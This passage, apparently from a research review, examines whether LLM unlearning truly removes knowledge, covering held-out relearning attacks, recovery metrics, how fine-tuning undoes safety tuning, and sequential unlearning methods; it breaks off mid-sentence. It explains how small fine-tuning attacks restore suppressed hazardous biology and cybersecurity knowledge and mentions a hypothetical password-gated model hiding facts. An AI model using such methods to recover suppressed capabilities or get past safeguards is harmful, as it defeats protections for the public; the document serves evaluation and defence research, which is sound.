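Deeb and Roger start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine a second model, trained on the records of a world where the year was 1949. If unlearning really removes this fact, the two models should end up with the same weights, apart from the random variation that any training involves. Let $Y$ be the true answer, $\theta$ the weights after the original training and $U$ the unlearning process. Removal then requires

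$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other.

Deeb and Roger use an attack to estimate how much information about unlearned facts remains in a model's weights, since nobody can calculate this for a model with billions of them. They collect facts chosen so that knowing some doesn't help in guessing the others, split them at random into sets $T$ and $V$, and give the attacker only $T$. After the developer unlearns both sets, the attacker fine-tunes the model on $T$, and the evaluator tests it with four-option questions about $V$.

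Correct answers on $V$ can come from guessing, from training on $T$, or from information still in the weights after unlearning. Guessing scores about 25%. Training on $T$ doesn't help if the facts are independent. For example, learning that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone date the release of Pac-Man. A score well above 25% must therefore come from information still in the weights. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (Roger, 2024) describes the fine-tuning as making the model "try" to answer. Unlearning suppressed both sets together, so training that undoes the suppression for $T$ tends to undo it for $V$ too.

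The independence of the facts also lets the attacker train for a long time without teaching the model the answers.

### Four sets of facts and three unlearning methods

Deeb and Roger divided each of four data sets into five parts of 157 questions. The attacker received four parts of each set, or 628 questions.

- *Years* covers major events of the 20th century and their dates.
- *MMLU* uses questions from the broad academic exam, grouped into ten categories so that $T$ and $V$ never share a subject.
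- *WMDP-Deduped* keeps 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP. A filter removed questions that test a skill through a repeated template, along with any pair that looked alike. It was harsh enough that most of the discarded questions were not really duplicates.
- *Random Birthdays* pairs invented names with random birth years.

The model, usually Llama 3 8B, had learned the material in the first three sets during pretraining, its initial training on general text. It could not have learned the birthdays that way, so the researchers fine-tuned it on them before unlearning them.

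The unlearning methods tested were RMU, gradient difference and random incorrect answers, which trains the model on sentences asserting each of the wrong options. The strength of each method was set so that the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on retained knowledge. The unlearning used plain sentences, while the attack and the evaluation used multiple-choice questions. An attacker needs several hundred true facts and the ability to fine-tune the model. The attack makes six passes over the facts at each of six learning rates, which takes little compute for a model of this size.

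RMU and gradient difference lowered the scores a great deal, and random incorrect answers lowered them less. After retraining on $T$, every unlearned model came close to its original accuracy on $V$ for the three pretrained sets, with recovery rates of at least 88%. Deeb and Roger found the same pattern in the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B. Even when they strengthened RMU until accuracy on retained questions fell to 25%, retraining brought back much of the score on Years. The need to protect other knowledge was therefore not the only reason the methods failed.

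The researchers also checked that the attack can recover facts known to be hidden in the model. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first half. The retain set contained other people's birthdays, which pushed the model to suppress particular people's birthdays rather than birthdays in general. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%.

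### Two ways to compute recovery

The 88% is a ratio of raw accuracies. Let $a_U$ be the unlearned model's accuracy on $V$ after retraining on $T$, and $a_O$ the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Deeb and Roger's recovery rate is

$$R_{\text{raw}}=\frac{a_U}{a_O}$$

The abstract describes this as a share of the accuracy before unlearning, but the formula uses the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. This is fairer because retraining on $T$ may improve the original model too.

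The raw ratio counts lucky guesses as recovered knowledge. Subtracting the chance score $c$, which is 25% here, from both accuracies gives the recovery above chance:

$$R_{\text{above chance}}=\frac{a_U-c}{a_O-c}$$

All the accuracies in the following example are invented. The original model scores 60% after retraining in the first three rows and 40% in the last.

| Invented case | Original, retrained | Unlearned, retrained | Raw ratio | Above chance |
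|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly everything returns | 60% | 57% | 95% | 91% |
| Part of it returns | 60% | 45% | 75% | 57% |
| Almost nothing returns | 60% | 27% | 45% | 6% |
| Harder questions | 40% | 30% | 75% | 33% |

The two measures agree when recovery is nearly complete and diverge as recovery falls. Judged by the raw ratio, the attacker in the third row got back almost half of the knowledge, but the model barely does better than guessing. Even perfect removal would leave a raw ratio of 42%. The second and fourth rows have the same raw ratio, but the model in the fourth row has recovered a much smaller share of the original model's knowledge.

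Deeb and Roger's main finding holds after correcting for chance. Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, reran the test on Llama 3 8B, which originally scored 54.7% to 65.6% on the three pretrained sets. At those scores, recovering 88% of the raw score means recovering about 78% to 81% of the score above chance. Their results on WMDP-Deduped vary more by method. With RMU, the score rose from 29.9% after unlearning to 64.9%, close to the original 65.6%. With random incorrect answers, it rose from 26.2% to 52.2%, which is 80% of the original score but only 67% of the original score above chance.

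### Facts taught by fine-tuning

On Random Birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and random incorrect answers stayed below 35%. If the original model scored around 99%, as it did in Guo and colleagues' run, accuracy after these two methods was also below 35%, or at most 13% recovery above chance. Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays, and its best score was 31.2%. On this test, the two methods left the model only slightly better at answering than one that had never learned the facts.

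The first version of the paper reported the opposite, but some names in its data set appeared twice with different birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, the researchers replaced them and reran the experiment, and most of the recovery disappeared for these two methods. Roger's post, published before the correction, still states that no technique came close to halving held-out accuracy on any of the four sets.

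Guo and colleagues' figures don't fit the corrected result. Gradient ascent lowered birthday accuracy to 23.5%, and retraining raised it back to 87.2%. They may have used the uncorrected birthdays, or their unlearning may have worked differently. The evidence that unlearning can remove fine-tuned facts comes from few experiments.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, and they warn that testing on facts taught this way can make unlearning look more durable than it is. Later work supports part of this. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared real faces with invented people, and real landmarks with fictitious ones, in two models that handle images and text. They taught the models the invented items by fine-tuning, then used NPO with the same settings to unlearn both the real and invented items. Performance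 on the invented items collapsed within the first pass over the data, while performance on the real ones declined much more slowly.

They also give a theoretical reason. A developer can always remove fine-tuned knowledge without harming what the model knew before by restoring the checkpoint from before fine-tuning, but no such checkpoint exists for pretrained knowledge. Under their assumptions, which tie the forgotten concept to other concepts in the same weights, forgetting it by a given amount must do at least some damage to the others. However, these results concern how easily a model stops producing facts, not whether an attacker can recover them.

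*Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) comes closer to answering the second question. When its researchers sampled many answers from unlearned models, the best one often had a ROUGE score above 0.80 for pretrained knowledge but about 0.60 for TOFU. They point out that on TOFU the unlearning method has the exact text that taught the model the facts. Developers usually don't have that text for pretrained knowledge.

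TOFU is therefore more useful for exposing weak methods than for showing that a method is safe. If an attacker can recover facts about its invented authors after unlearning, as Yoon and colleagues did, there is little reason to expect the same unlearning method to remove pretrained facts. A method that resists recovery on TOFU has passed an easier test than removing pretrained facts. This limitation is hard to avoid, because training a reference model that never saw the facts is practical only when the facts are invented. Six of the eight earlier image-and-text benchmarks that Chew and colleagues list also rely on fine-tuned knowledge.

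### Objections and replies

The test is meant to detect suppressed facts, and it still does so if retraining restores only the test format. An unlearned model may have stopped answering multiple-choice questions properly, and retraining on 628 of them may restore that ability. But practice in giving a letter doesn't reveal which letter is right. If the model had lost only the format and still knew the facts, then the facts had been suppressed.

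A more serious version is that practice on some questions teaches the model to guess the answers to others. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictional authors. Its accuracy on other TOFU questions rose significantly, although it had never learned the answers. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, noticed that answer length was a possible cue in WMDP's cybersecurity questions. The correct option was the longest in 11 of the 21 questions where the attack raised accuracy, but in only one of the other seven. These 28 questions are too few to settle whether the model used that cue.

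Deeb and Roger could largely rule out guessing for the birthdays by comparing against a model never trained on them, but they had no such model for facts learned in pretraining. Some of the recovery on WMDP-Deduped and MMLU may therefore come from cues in the questions. Years questions are less likely to give such cues because their options are typically four nearby dates of equal length, so Years provides the strongest evidence of the three sets that the facts were still in the model.

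Feng and colleagues also found that the result depends on how the evaluator determines the model's answer. They fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on retain-set data. When they took the most probable letter as the model's answer, accuracy on WMDP biology tended to return to its original level. When they compared the probabilities of each answer's full text, accuracy recovered much less, especially after NPO. The recovery in letter accuracy can show that information remains, as long as guessing doesn't explain it, but it doesn't show that an attacker could get the model to write the information out.

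The attack also requires true facts from the set that the developer wanted to erase, and a real attacker may have none. Deeb and Roger reply that the test measures what is in the weights and does not predict how someone will attack the model. The developer already has the facts, and a jailbreak that needs none might also extract any that the test recovers. A real attacker may well know part of a subject and want the rest. He may not need even that, because harmless text can restore unlearned knowledge.

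A commenter on Roger's post worried that even a perfect method for removing everything about Harry Potter from a model might leave a hole so distinctive in shape that a little related text would restore the rest. Roger replied that if fine-tuning can easily recover the facts from the hole, an attacker can do it too. This reply is persuasive for independent facts, because if the date of a particular event can be recovered from the hole, that date is still in the weights by Deeb and Roger's definition.

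As with other relearning tests, a failed attack doesn't prove removal. Deeb and Roger concede that a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that retraining on some facts would not recover the others. The comments on Roger's post describe a model that resists fine-tuning and gives the hazardous facts only when a prompt contains a password. The test would miss those facts even though the model still had all of them. The test also can't cover general skills such as programming, because nobody can split a skill into parts so that learning some doesn't help with the others.

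### Later versions of the test

Guo and colleagues replaced the ratio with a difference, the accuracy after the attack minus the accuracy before it. This makes a method look good if it barely unlearned anything. On the birthdays, the attack raised accuracy from 71.3% to 78.3% after unlearning with NPO, and from 36.9% to 43.9% after unlearning with Guo and colleagues' own method. Both gains are 7 points, although the final accuracy was far lower with the second method. Reporting the accuracy after the attack next to the original score and the chance score avoids this problem.

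*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) found that the attack is stronger against RMU when it trains on ordinary text about the supplied facts instead of multiple-choice questions. A low recovery rate after training on multiple-choice questions may therefore underestimate how much knowledge a model retains.

Sondej and Yang kept the same split, giving the attacker four fifths of the facts and using one fifth for evaluation, but changed how much damage unlearning was allowed to do. They argue that Deeb and Roger found almost no durable unlearning because their experiments allowed too much harm to retained knowledge. In Sondej and Yang's account, unlearning breaks general representations that many facts share, and training on any of those facts repairs them. For example, when they made a small model less likely to name Paris as the capital of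 France, the same update affected Madrid as the capital of Spain 84% as strongly.

In 50 runs with variants of Sondej and Yang's own method, the attack did not reverse forgetting that occurred before the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%, but it could usually reverse later forgetting. They found the 0.1% limit by trial and error, on one model and one set of cybersecurity questions, so it may not hold elsewhere. When they held two older methods, gradient difference and another baseline, to the same limit on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, neither lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.

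## Repeated safety tuning

The experiments so far gave each model one round of unlearning and then attacked it. A deployed model gets much more training, as its developer adds refusals when new misuses emerge and customers fine-tune it between those updates. Each extra round of safety tuning might remove a little more of the unwanted knowledge, or it might only suppress it again. The evidence favours suppression, although most of it comes from models that had safety tuning without any unlearning.

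### Alternating harmful fine-tuning with safety sessions

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models*, put models through a repeating cycle of harmful fine-tuning and safety tuning. Their main model was LLaMA-7B, and they repeated the test on two versions of the older GPT-2, with 774 million and 334 million weights. The unsafe behaviour was social bias. They took questions from BBQ, a benchmark of short scenes involving two people, and used those where the scene gives too little information to answer. The right answer is "unknown". To make an unsafe example, they replaced "unknown" with the stereotypical choice. The bias score is

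$$s=(1-a)\left(2\,\frac{n_{\text{stereotype}}}{n_{\text{answered}}}-1\right)$$

where $a$ is the share of questions the model gets right, $n_{\text{answered}}$ is the number of questions on which it names one of the two people, and $n_{\text{stereotype}}$ is the number of those answers that follow the stereotype. A model that always answers "unknown" scores 0, and one that always picks the stereotype scores 1.

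The researchers safety-tuned LLaMA-7B, then fine-tuned it on a mixture of biased examples, unbiased examples and ordinary tasks, much like the chat logs a company might use to build a customer service bot. Then they safety-tuned it again. They repeated this sequence with toxic language, which they scored with an automatic classifier.

| Stage | Bias | Toxicity | Ordinary question answering (bias run) |
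|---|---|---|---|
| After the first safety tuning | 0.00 | 0.03 | 45.7 |
| After fine-tuning on the mixture | 0.57 | 0.45 | 82.4 |
| After the second safety tuning | 0.01 | 0.05 | 75.7 |
| After fine-tuning on a filtered mixture instead | 0.08 | 0.11 | 83.1 |

Safety tuning works very well, judging by the third row. It brought bias back down to almost nothing, but the model lost some of the useful skills it had just learned.

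In the alternating experiment, Zhao and colleagues repeated the cycle with the same data, giving each session 2,000 training steps. They used 5,000 mixed examples and 2,500 unbiased ones, and measured bias on 5,000 other questions. The bias came back immediately with each new exposure and grew stronger over the long run, even though every safety session had suppressed it. The smaller models behaved similarly. The researchers plot the bias scores over several sessions but give no table of values, so the size of the increase is hard to state.

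Each exposure used the same biased examples, so some of the bias must have come from learning them again. The experiment also lacks a control model that was trained for equally long on other data and then exposed to the biased examples for the first time. Such a model might also learn them quickly because it had practiced the question format. The result still shows that safety tuning gave the model no lasting protection. If each session had removed part of the bias, the next exposure should have had less effect, but it had more.

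Filtering the data worked far better than safety tuning over repeated sessions, although it left slightly more bias after a single round (0.08 against 0.01). The developer first trains a trial copy of the model on the whole mixture and gives it 1,000 steps of safety tuning. The copy tends to stop reproducing unsafe examples, so the developer drops every example whose word overlap with the copy's output has fallen by more than 0.1. The developer then returns to the checkpoint from before the mixture and trains it on the remaining examples. Filtering did better over repeated sessions because most of the biased examples never reached the model, which left little for the next exposure to revive.

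The filter mainly suppresses the kind of content its safety examples cover, a limitation that applies to safety tuning in general. The model's overlap with the toxic examples it had learned fell by about 60% when the safety examples were non-toxic text. It fell by only about 19% when the safety examples concerned bias, roughly the same as for unrelated material. More sessions with the same examples would therefore not necessarily suppress other kinds of content.

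### What safety tuning changes in the weights

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, offer an explanation for why so much survives. They trained small models on an artificial language in which each prompt combines an operation with some text. Whether a prompt is unsafe depends on the combination, much as "design" is harmless with "bicycle" and harmful with "bomb". Safety tuning taught the models to answer unsafe prompts with a single "null" token. They compared supervised training on refusals, direct preference optimization, and a form of unlearning that trains the model to refuse and to avoid the unsafe answer. They also checked several findings on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B by comparing the base models with the safety-tuned chat versions.

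Let $W$ be the weights of one layer before safety tuning and $\Delta W$ the change that safety tuning makes. For an input $x$, the tuned layer computes

$$(W+\Delta W)\,x = Wx+\Delta W x$$

Jain and colleagues found that $\Delta W x$ is close to zero for safe prompts and much larger for unsafe ones. They also found that the outputs of $\Delta W$ are nearly at right angles to everything $W$ can output, much more so than after ordinary instruction tuning. Vectors at right angles can't cancel each other, so the tuned layer still computes almost the same $Wx$ as before and adds a signal that steers the model toward refusal.

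To test this, the researchers replaced $\Delta W$ with $\alpha\,\Delta W$ and varied $\alpha$. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 increasingly separated the activations for unsafe prompts from those for safe ones. Raising it above 1 made a weakly tuned model harder to jailbreak without harming its answers to safe prompts. The effect of safety tuning can thus be scaled up or down, and setting $\alpha=0$ restores the original model.

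This suggests why a little later training can undo so much of the safety tuning. The later training only has to offset a small change that acts along a few directions, rather than build knowledge of a subject into $W$ from nothing. This explanation is an inference, because the main experiments scaled $\Delta W$ by hand and did not train it away. The closest measurements also cover only the last two blocks of small models, but they include a form of unlearning as well as refusal training, and all three methods produced the same kind of change.

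Repeating the tuning adds little to $\Delta W$ once the model refuses reliably. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) write the training signal in supervised fine-tuning as $\pi-p$, the probability the model gives each token minus the target probability. If the model already gives the refusal a probability of 0.99, the remaining error is only 0.01, so another session on the same refusals has almost nothing to correct, regardless of how much the model still knows. If someone has broken the refusals since the last session, there is again an error to correct, but only until the refusals return.

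Huang and colleagues go further and argue that strong safety tuning can make its own reversal easier. Let $S$ be the probability that a model gives a safe reply. In the simplest case of their formula, one small step of later fine-tuning changes the log-odds of a safe reply in proportion to

$$-S\,C_{+}+(1-S)\,C_{-}+D$$

Here $C_{+}$ measures how concentrated the model's safe replies are. It is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens, and it approaches 1 when every safe reply begins the same way. $C_{-}$ is the same quantity for unsafe replies, and $D$ is the pull of the new training data. The paper calls the first two terms together the rebound force.

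In an invented example, a model has $S=0.95$ and very varied unsafe replies, so $C_{-}=0.05$. The rebound force is about $-0.85$ if nearly all its refusals open with the same words and $C_{+}=0.9$, but only about $-0.19$ if its refusals are more varied and $C_{+}=0.2$. Safety tuning typically produces uniform refusals, and more rounds could make them more uniform. The formula holds only for small steps and assumes that the effect of training on one text on another stays roughly constant. In controlled experiments, however, less varied tuning data was associated with stronger reversal.

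The same study found that after later fine-tuning had weakened a model's safe behaviour, training on the original safety data restored it in less time than it had first taken to establish. But the harmful behaviour may also return faster each time, as it did for Zhao and colleagues, so faster repairs don't necessarily mean that the safety tuning is becoming more durable.

### A gate model

These findings fit a simple picture in which a model's knowledge and its tendency to express it are separate quantities. The numbers in the following toy model are all invented.

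Let $k$ be the strength of the knowledge and $g$ the opening of a gate on its expression, both between 0 and 1. The knowledge that shows up in the model's answers is

$$b=k\,g$$

A benchmark measures only $b$. Suppression lowers $b$ by shutting the gate, and removal lowers it by reducing $k$.

Suppose each step of a relearning attack opens the gate $g$ by 0.02 and strengthens the knowledge $k$ by 0.002, each up to a limit of 1. The gate moves ten times faster because lifting a refusal takes a smaller change than learning a subject. The attacker stops when $b$ reaches 0.8. A reference model that was never trained on the subject starts with no knowledge and an open gate ($k=0$, $g=1$), so it needs $0.8/0.002=400$ steps.

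Suppose a developer repeats safety tuning on a model that starts with $k=1$. After each session, an experimenter attacks a copy of the model and then discards the copy, so the attacks don't change the original. The table gives the number of steps each attack takes under three assumptions about what a session does to the model.

| Safety sessions so far | Shuts the gate | Halves the knowledge, gate stays open | Shuts the gate and removes 10% of the knowledge |
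|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 150 | 41 |
| 2 | 40 | 275 | 45 |
| 3 | 40 | 338 | 49 |
| 4 | 40 | 369 | 72 |

If safety tuning only blocks access to knowledge, every attack takes 40 steps, compared with 400 for the reference, regardless of how many sessions came before. If it removes knowledge, each attack takes more steps than the last, approaching the reference's 400.

An experimenter could easily miss slow removal, as the last column shows. After three sessions, the model has lost 27% of its knowledge, yet the attack takes only nine steps longer than it would with a gate alone. Most of that loss shows up in the step count only when the remaining knowledge falls well below the attacker's target, so a flat step count over two or three rounds is weak evidence that nothing is being removed.

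Zhao and colleagues exposed the same model each time, whereas this design exposes a copy. In the toy model, each of their exposures would raise $k$, while the safety sessions would move only $g$. Bias would vanish after every safety session and reach a higher peak at the next exposure, until $k$ reached its limit. Zhao and colleagues' curves show this pattern, which is hard to explain if the sessions were removing much of what the model had learned.

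Slower relearning would not prove that the knowledge was removed, though. The gate in the toy model can't go below 0, but in a real network, more refusal training might make the refusals take longer to undo while leaving the knowledge intact. Deeb and Roger's held-out facts test can help distinguish this from removal, because if many facts share a gate, retraining on some of them also opens it for the facts the attacker didn't supply.

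### Refusal training and unlearning under the same attack

On this account, a method that only teaches refusal should be easier to reverse than one that also weakens the model's knowledge of the facts. Yoon and colleagues compared the two directly in 2026. They reused their TOFU test, in which a model must withhold the full names of ten invented authors. They safety-tuned some copies of the model, either by training them to answer "I don't know" (IDK) or by direct preference optimization (DPO), and used gradient ascent or NPO on the others. They then attacked every copy with the form set, which asks for other authors' names in the same wording.

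The refusal-trained models stopped giving the names sooner, which looked like faster forgetting, but under the attack they recovered almost completely within a few steps. The unlearned models also recovered names, but their success rate stayed consistently lower. The researchers plot these results without listing the values, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Both refusal methods act most strongly on how the answer begins, which is what this attack retrains. Gradient ascent and NPO also lower the probability of the name, so the attack has more to restore. In the toy model, refusal training changes only $g$, while gradient ascent and NPO change $g$ a lot and may change $k$ a little. The change to $k$ can't be large, because the attack still recovered most of the names after gradient ascent.

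This ranking doesn't hold for every kind of unlearning. In the 2024 tests with retain-set examples, refusal training held up less well than NPO but better than RMU. RMU's noise in one layer appears to be even easier to remove than a refusal. How well a method holds up depends on where it makes its changes, which varies among unlearning methods.

In *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that continued refusal training may leave harmful knowledge in a model. They therefore used gradient ascent to unlearn harmful knowledge from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which already had safety tuning. When they trained only a few middle layers and froze the neurons most important for general knowledge, resistance to an automated jailbreak improved more than fourfold, while average accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by about 0.15%. This is a good result for a model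 that users can reach only through an interface. But a jailbreak test measures whether prompts can get past a model's safeguards, so it can't show how much harmful knowledge the model retains.

### Later training on an unlearned model

The most direct test would be to unlearn a set of facts, run several rounds of safety tuning, and after each round compare how quickly the model relearns the facts with how quickly a model never trained on them learns them. No published study appears to have done this, whether with refusal training, preference tuning or reinforcement learning. The closest evidence comes from studies that ran a single round of some other training after unlearning.

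In *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025), researchers made a model unlearn BBC news articles from the MUSE benchmark, which damaged its general ability to answer questions. To repair that ability, they fine-tuned the model on a large public collection of instructions and responses, a step that looks much like ordinary post-training.

| Score | After unlearning | After instruction tuning |
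|---|---|---|
| Questions about the forgotten news | 40.2 | 58.1 |
| Questions about the retained news | 51.6 | 53.8 |
| Reciting the forgotten articles | 12.3 | 14.3 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 33.2 | 40.8 |

The researchers consider it unlikely that the instructions overlapped with the news articles, and conclude that the knowledge was still in the weights. Some of the 17.9-point gain on forgotten news probably reflects a restored ability to answer questions at all. But scores on retained news rose by only 2.2 points, so most of the gain seems specific to what the model was supposed to have forgotten. A reference model with the same instruction tuning would have shown how much of the gain came from recovered knowledge. The model barely improved at reciting the articles, which suggests that instruction tuning restores facts more readily than exact wording.

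This matters for safety tuning because developers usually mix refusals with ordinary helpful answers to keep the model from refusing everything. Training on the refusals might add a second barrier to the unlearned knowledge, while training on the helpful answers undoes the first barrier, the unlearning itself. A benchmark score could then stay the same or even fall while the model became easier to attack. Only an experiment can show which effect is stronger.

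Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, tried to make unlearning survive later training. Their method, invariant LLM unlearning or ILU, adds a penalty to an existing unlearning objective $\ell_u$:

$$\min_\theta\;\ell_u(\theta)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial\,\ell(w\cdot\theta;\,D)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1}\right)^{2}$$

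Here $D$ is a data set for some harmless task, $\ell$ is the model's loss on it, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The notation $w\cdot\theta$ means the model with its outputs multiplied by a dummy number $w$, which equals 1. The penalty is small when changing $w$ slightly would barely change the loss. It is meant to leave little for later training on harmless tasks to change, so that such training is less likely to move the weights back toward the original model. The penalty measures only one direction of change out of billions, so whether it works has to be tested.

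Wang and colleagues used school mathematics problems as $D$, then fine-tuned Zephyr-7B on six tasks, including mathematics, news classification, film reviews and paraphrase detection, training on each until accuracy levelled off. In a separate attack, they fine-tuned the model for one epoch on 60 examples from the forget set. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where lower accuracy means less visible knowledge.

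| Model | Before later training | During the six tasks, average | After 60 forget-set examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 64% | 63% | Not tested |
| RMU | 32% | 58% | 64% |
| RMU with ILU | 32% | 35% | 46% |
| NPO | 48% | 53% | 63% |
| NPO with ILU | 44% | 44% | 50% |

Training on tasks unrelated to biology undid most of RMU's effect, while RMU with ILU lost only three points. Five of the six tasks were new to ILU, so its protection extends beyond the mathematics data. Adding two more harmless data sets to the penalty didn't help. Using the forget set as $D$ worked less well, probably because unlearning pushes the model's loss on that text up while the penalty pushes the model to settle on it. On the MUSE news articles, training on a commonsense task after NPO raised the recitation score from 2.5 to 57.3, close to the 58.4 measured before unlearning, but the score stayed at zero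 with ILU.

Wang and colleagues also compared the direction in which later training moved the weights with the direction in which unlearning had moved them. After plain NPO, later training partly reversed the unlearning, with a cosine of −0.41 between the two directions (−1 would be an exact reversal). With ILU the cosine was 0.09, close to a right angle, which means later training left the unlearning changes mostly intact.

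In the gate model, ILU could have either locked the gate or reduced the knowledge behind it, and both would produce these results. The attack with forget-set examples raised the score of RMU with ILU from 32% to 46%, so some knowledge was easy to recover, but without a reference model that never learned the material, it is unclear how much of the gain was ordinary learning. The test also put each model through only one round of training on one task. Weight changes that survive one round of training on film reviews might gradually disappear over ten rounds of training on mixed refusals and helpful answers, especially if some of the helpful answers deal with biology.

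## Successive rounds of unlearning

An unlearned model's later training may include more unlearning. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, give the example of Alice, who asks a company to delete her data, and Bob, who asks 31 days later. On their reading of European privacy law, the company has 30 days to meet each request, so it has to unlearn Alice's data first and then Bob's from the updated model. A large provider could go through hundreds of such rounds. *ICCU* (2026) calls updating the model after every request impractical, so developers would probably process requests in periodic batches.

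### How a sequence of deletions can fail

Knowledge removed in earlier rounds can return because each new round trains the same weights again. Most unlearning methods include ordinary training on a retain set, so every later round could cause some benign relearning of what earlier rounds suppressed.

General ability can also erode. If each round removed 1% of a model's remaining ability (an invented figure), the loss would go unnoticed after one round, but only about 37% would remain after a hundred. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) notes that errors in forgetting can also accumulate, even when they are too small to matter in one round.

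Rounds can also interfere with one another when their subjects overlap. According to Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, overlapping requests repeatedly suppress the same common words until the model loses the distinctions those words express. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) measured a related effect on TOFU, using NPO with retain-set training to unlearn five sets of facts in turn. Before each round, the model's probabilities for the answers it was about to forget had already dropped substantially. Applying the usual amount of unlearning to these partly forgotten facts does needless damage. Unlearning the sets in sequence reduced the model's general performance more than unlearning each independently, for about the same amount of forgetting.

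### The sustainability test in MUSE

The last of MUSE's six criteria, sustainability, measures how a model's scores change as unlearning requests accumulate. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on BBC news articles and split 3.3 million tokens of those articles into four forget sets of about 0.8 million each. They unlearned the sets one after another, using gradient ascent, NPO and versions of both with a term that protects the retain set. After each round they tested the model with questions about the retain set. Its score tended to fall significantly as requests accumulated, and they concluded that the methods were not ready for repeated use. They plot the decline but don't list the values.

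The original model scored 55.2 on the retained articles. A single round of either plain gradient ascent or plain NPO reduced this to zero, so further rounds could not lower it. The best of the protected versions kept 45.4 after one round. The four-round test tracks only the retained articles, so it doesn't show whether the first set of removed articles stayed forgotten after the fourth round.

Some of the erosion may come from the choice of retain data. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* repeated the four requests using a larger set of pretraining text as retain data, and both its own method and NPO preserved the model's performance well. MUSE doesn't specify when each round should stop, so the paper set its own number of training steps.

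Protecting a model's abilities can also weaken forgetting. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) ran the four requests with SimNPO, a version of NPO that needs no reference model. The score on retained news fell from 0.475 after the first request to 0.298 after the fourth. With an added term that separates the model's internal representations of forget and retain text, the score fell only from 0.423 to 0.410. But the forgetting score for each request dropped from 0.839 to 0.604 with the added term, while it rose from 0.556 to 1.000 without it.

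### Results after five and 300 requests

Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, try to stop later rounds from disturbing earlier ones. Their method, COP, records the main directions of the activations that each forget set produces at the input of each layer. Let the columns of $V$ be those directions for all earlier forget sets, each of length one and at right angles to the others, and let $G$ be the gradient for the layer's weights in the current round. COP replaces $G$ with

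$$\tilde G=G\,(I-VV^\top)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. For any input $x$ made up of the recorded directions, $VV^\top x=x$ and so $\tilde G x=0$. The update then leaves the layer's response to $x$ unchanged, and the new round can neither restore the earlier facts nor suppress them further. In practice the protection is approximate, since COP keeps at most 256 directions per request and discards the rest.

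They tested COP on five TOFU requests, each covering two invented authors and 40 questions. The table gives their results for Llama-3.2-3B. *Utility* is TOFU's model utility. Exact memorisation is the share of answer tokens that the model predicts correctly, given the correct preceding tokens. Both forgetting scores pool all five requests.

| Method | Utility after request 1 | Utility after request 5 | ROUGE on forgotten answers | Exact memorisation |
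|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.641 | 0.224 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Gradient ascent with COP | 0.641 | 0.566 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| NPO | 0.658 | 0.456 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| NPO with COP | 0.614 | 0.571 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| O³ | 0.664 | 0.639 | 0.34 | 0.91 |
| ALKN | 0.436 | 0.040 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

O³ and ALKN are earlier methods for handling repeated unlearning requests. O³ leaves the original weights unchanged and trains an add-on, which a detector switches on when a question resembles the forget data. ALKN is designed to change different weights for each request, and it unlearns more gently where previous requests have already changed the model.

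The models with the lowest forgetting scores were also the most damaged. After five rounds, models unlearned with gradient ascent or ALKN had nearly stopped reproducing the forgotten answers, but they had also lost most of what they should have kept. COP prevented much of that loss, and its ROUGE scores of 0.33 and 0.38 are close to those Maini and colleagues measured on a different model that had never seen the biographies. The model unlearned with O³ kept the most utility but still predicted 91% of the forgotten answers' tokens.

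The comparison uses a single run of each method. COP has nothing to protect in the first round, so the difference in utility at that point between NPO with COP (0.614) and without it (0.658) must come from different tuning. COP also eventually runs out of free directions. A layer with 2,048 inputs would have none left after eight requests that each used the full 256.

Belieni and colleagues repeated the test on RWKU, a benchmark about real people whom models know from pretraining, with five successive requests to forget four people each. After the last request, ROUGE on the forgotten people was 0.04 for NPO with COP and 0.12 for plain NPO. The two methods had almost identical utility.

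Xu and colleagues went up to 300 requests, using synthetic personal, copyrighted and harmful text. Their method, FIT, filters out repetitive parts of requests, picks a harsher or milder unlearning method for each one, and updates only the quarter of the layers most relevant to it. They compare the result with a reference model fine-tuned only on the retained text:

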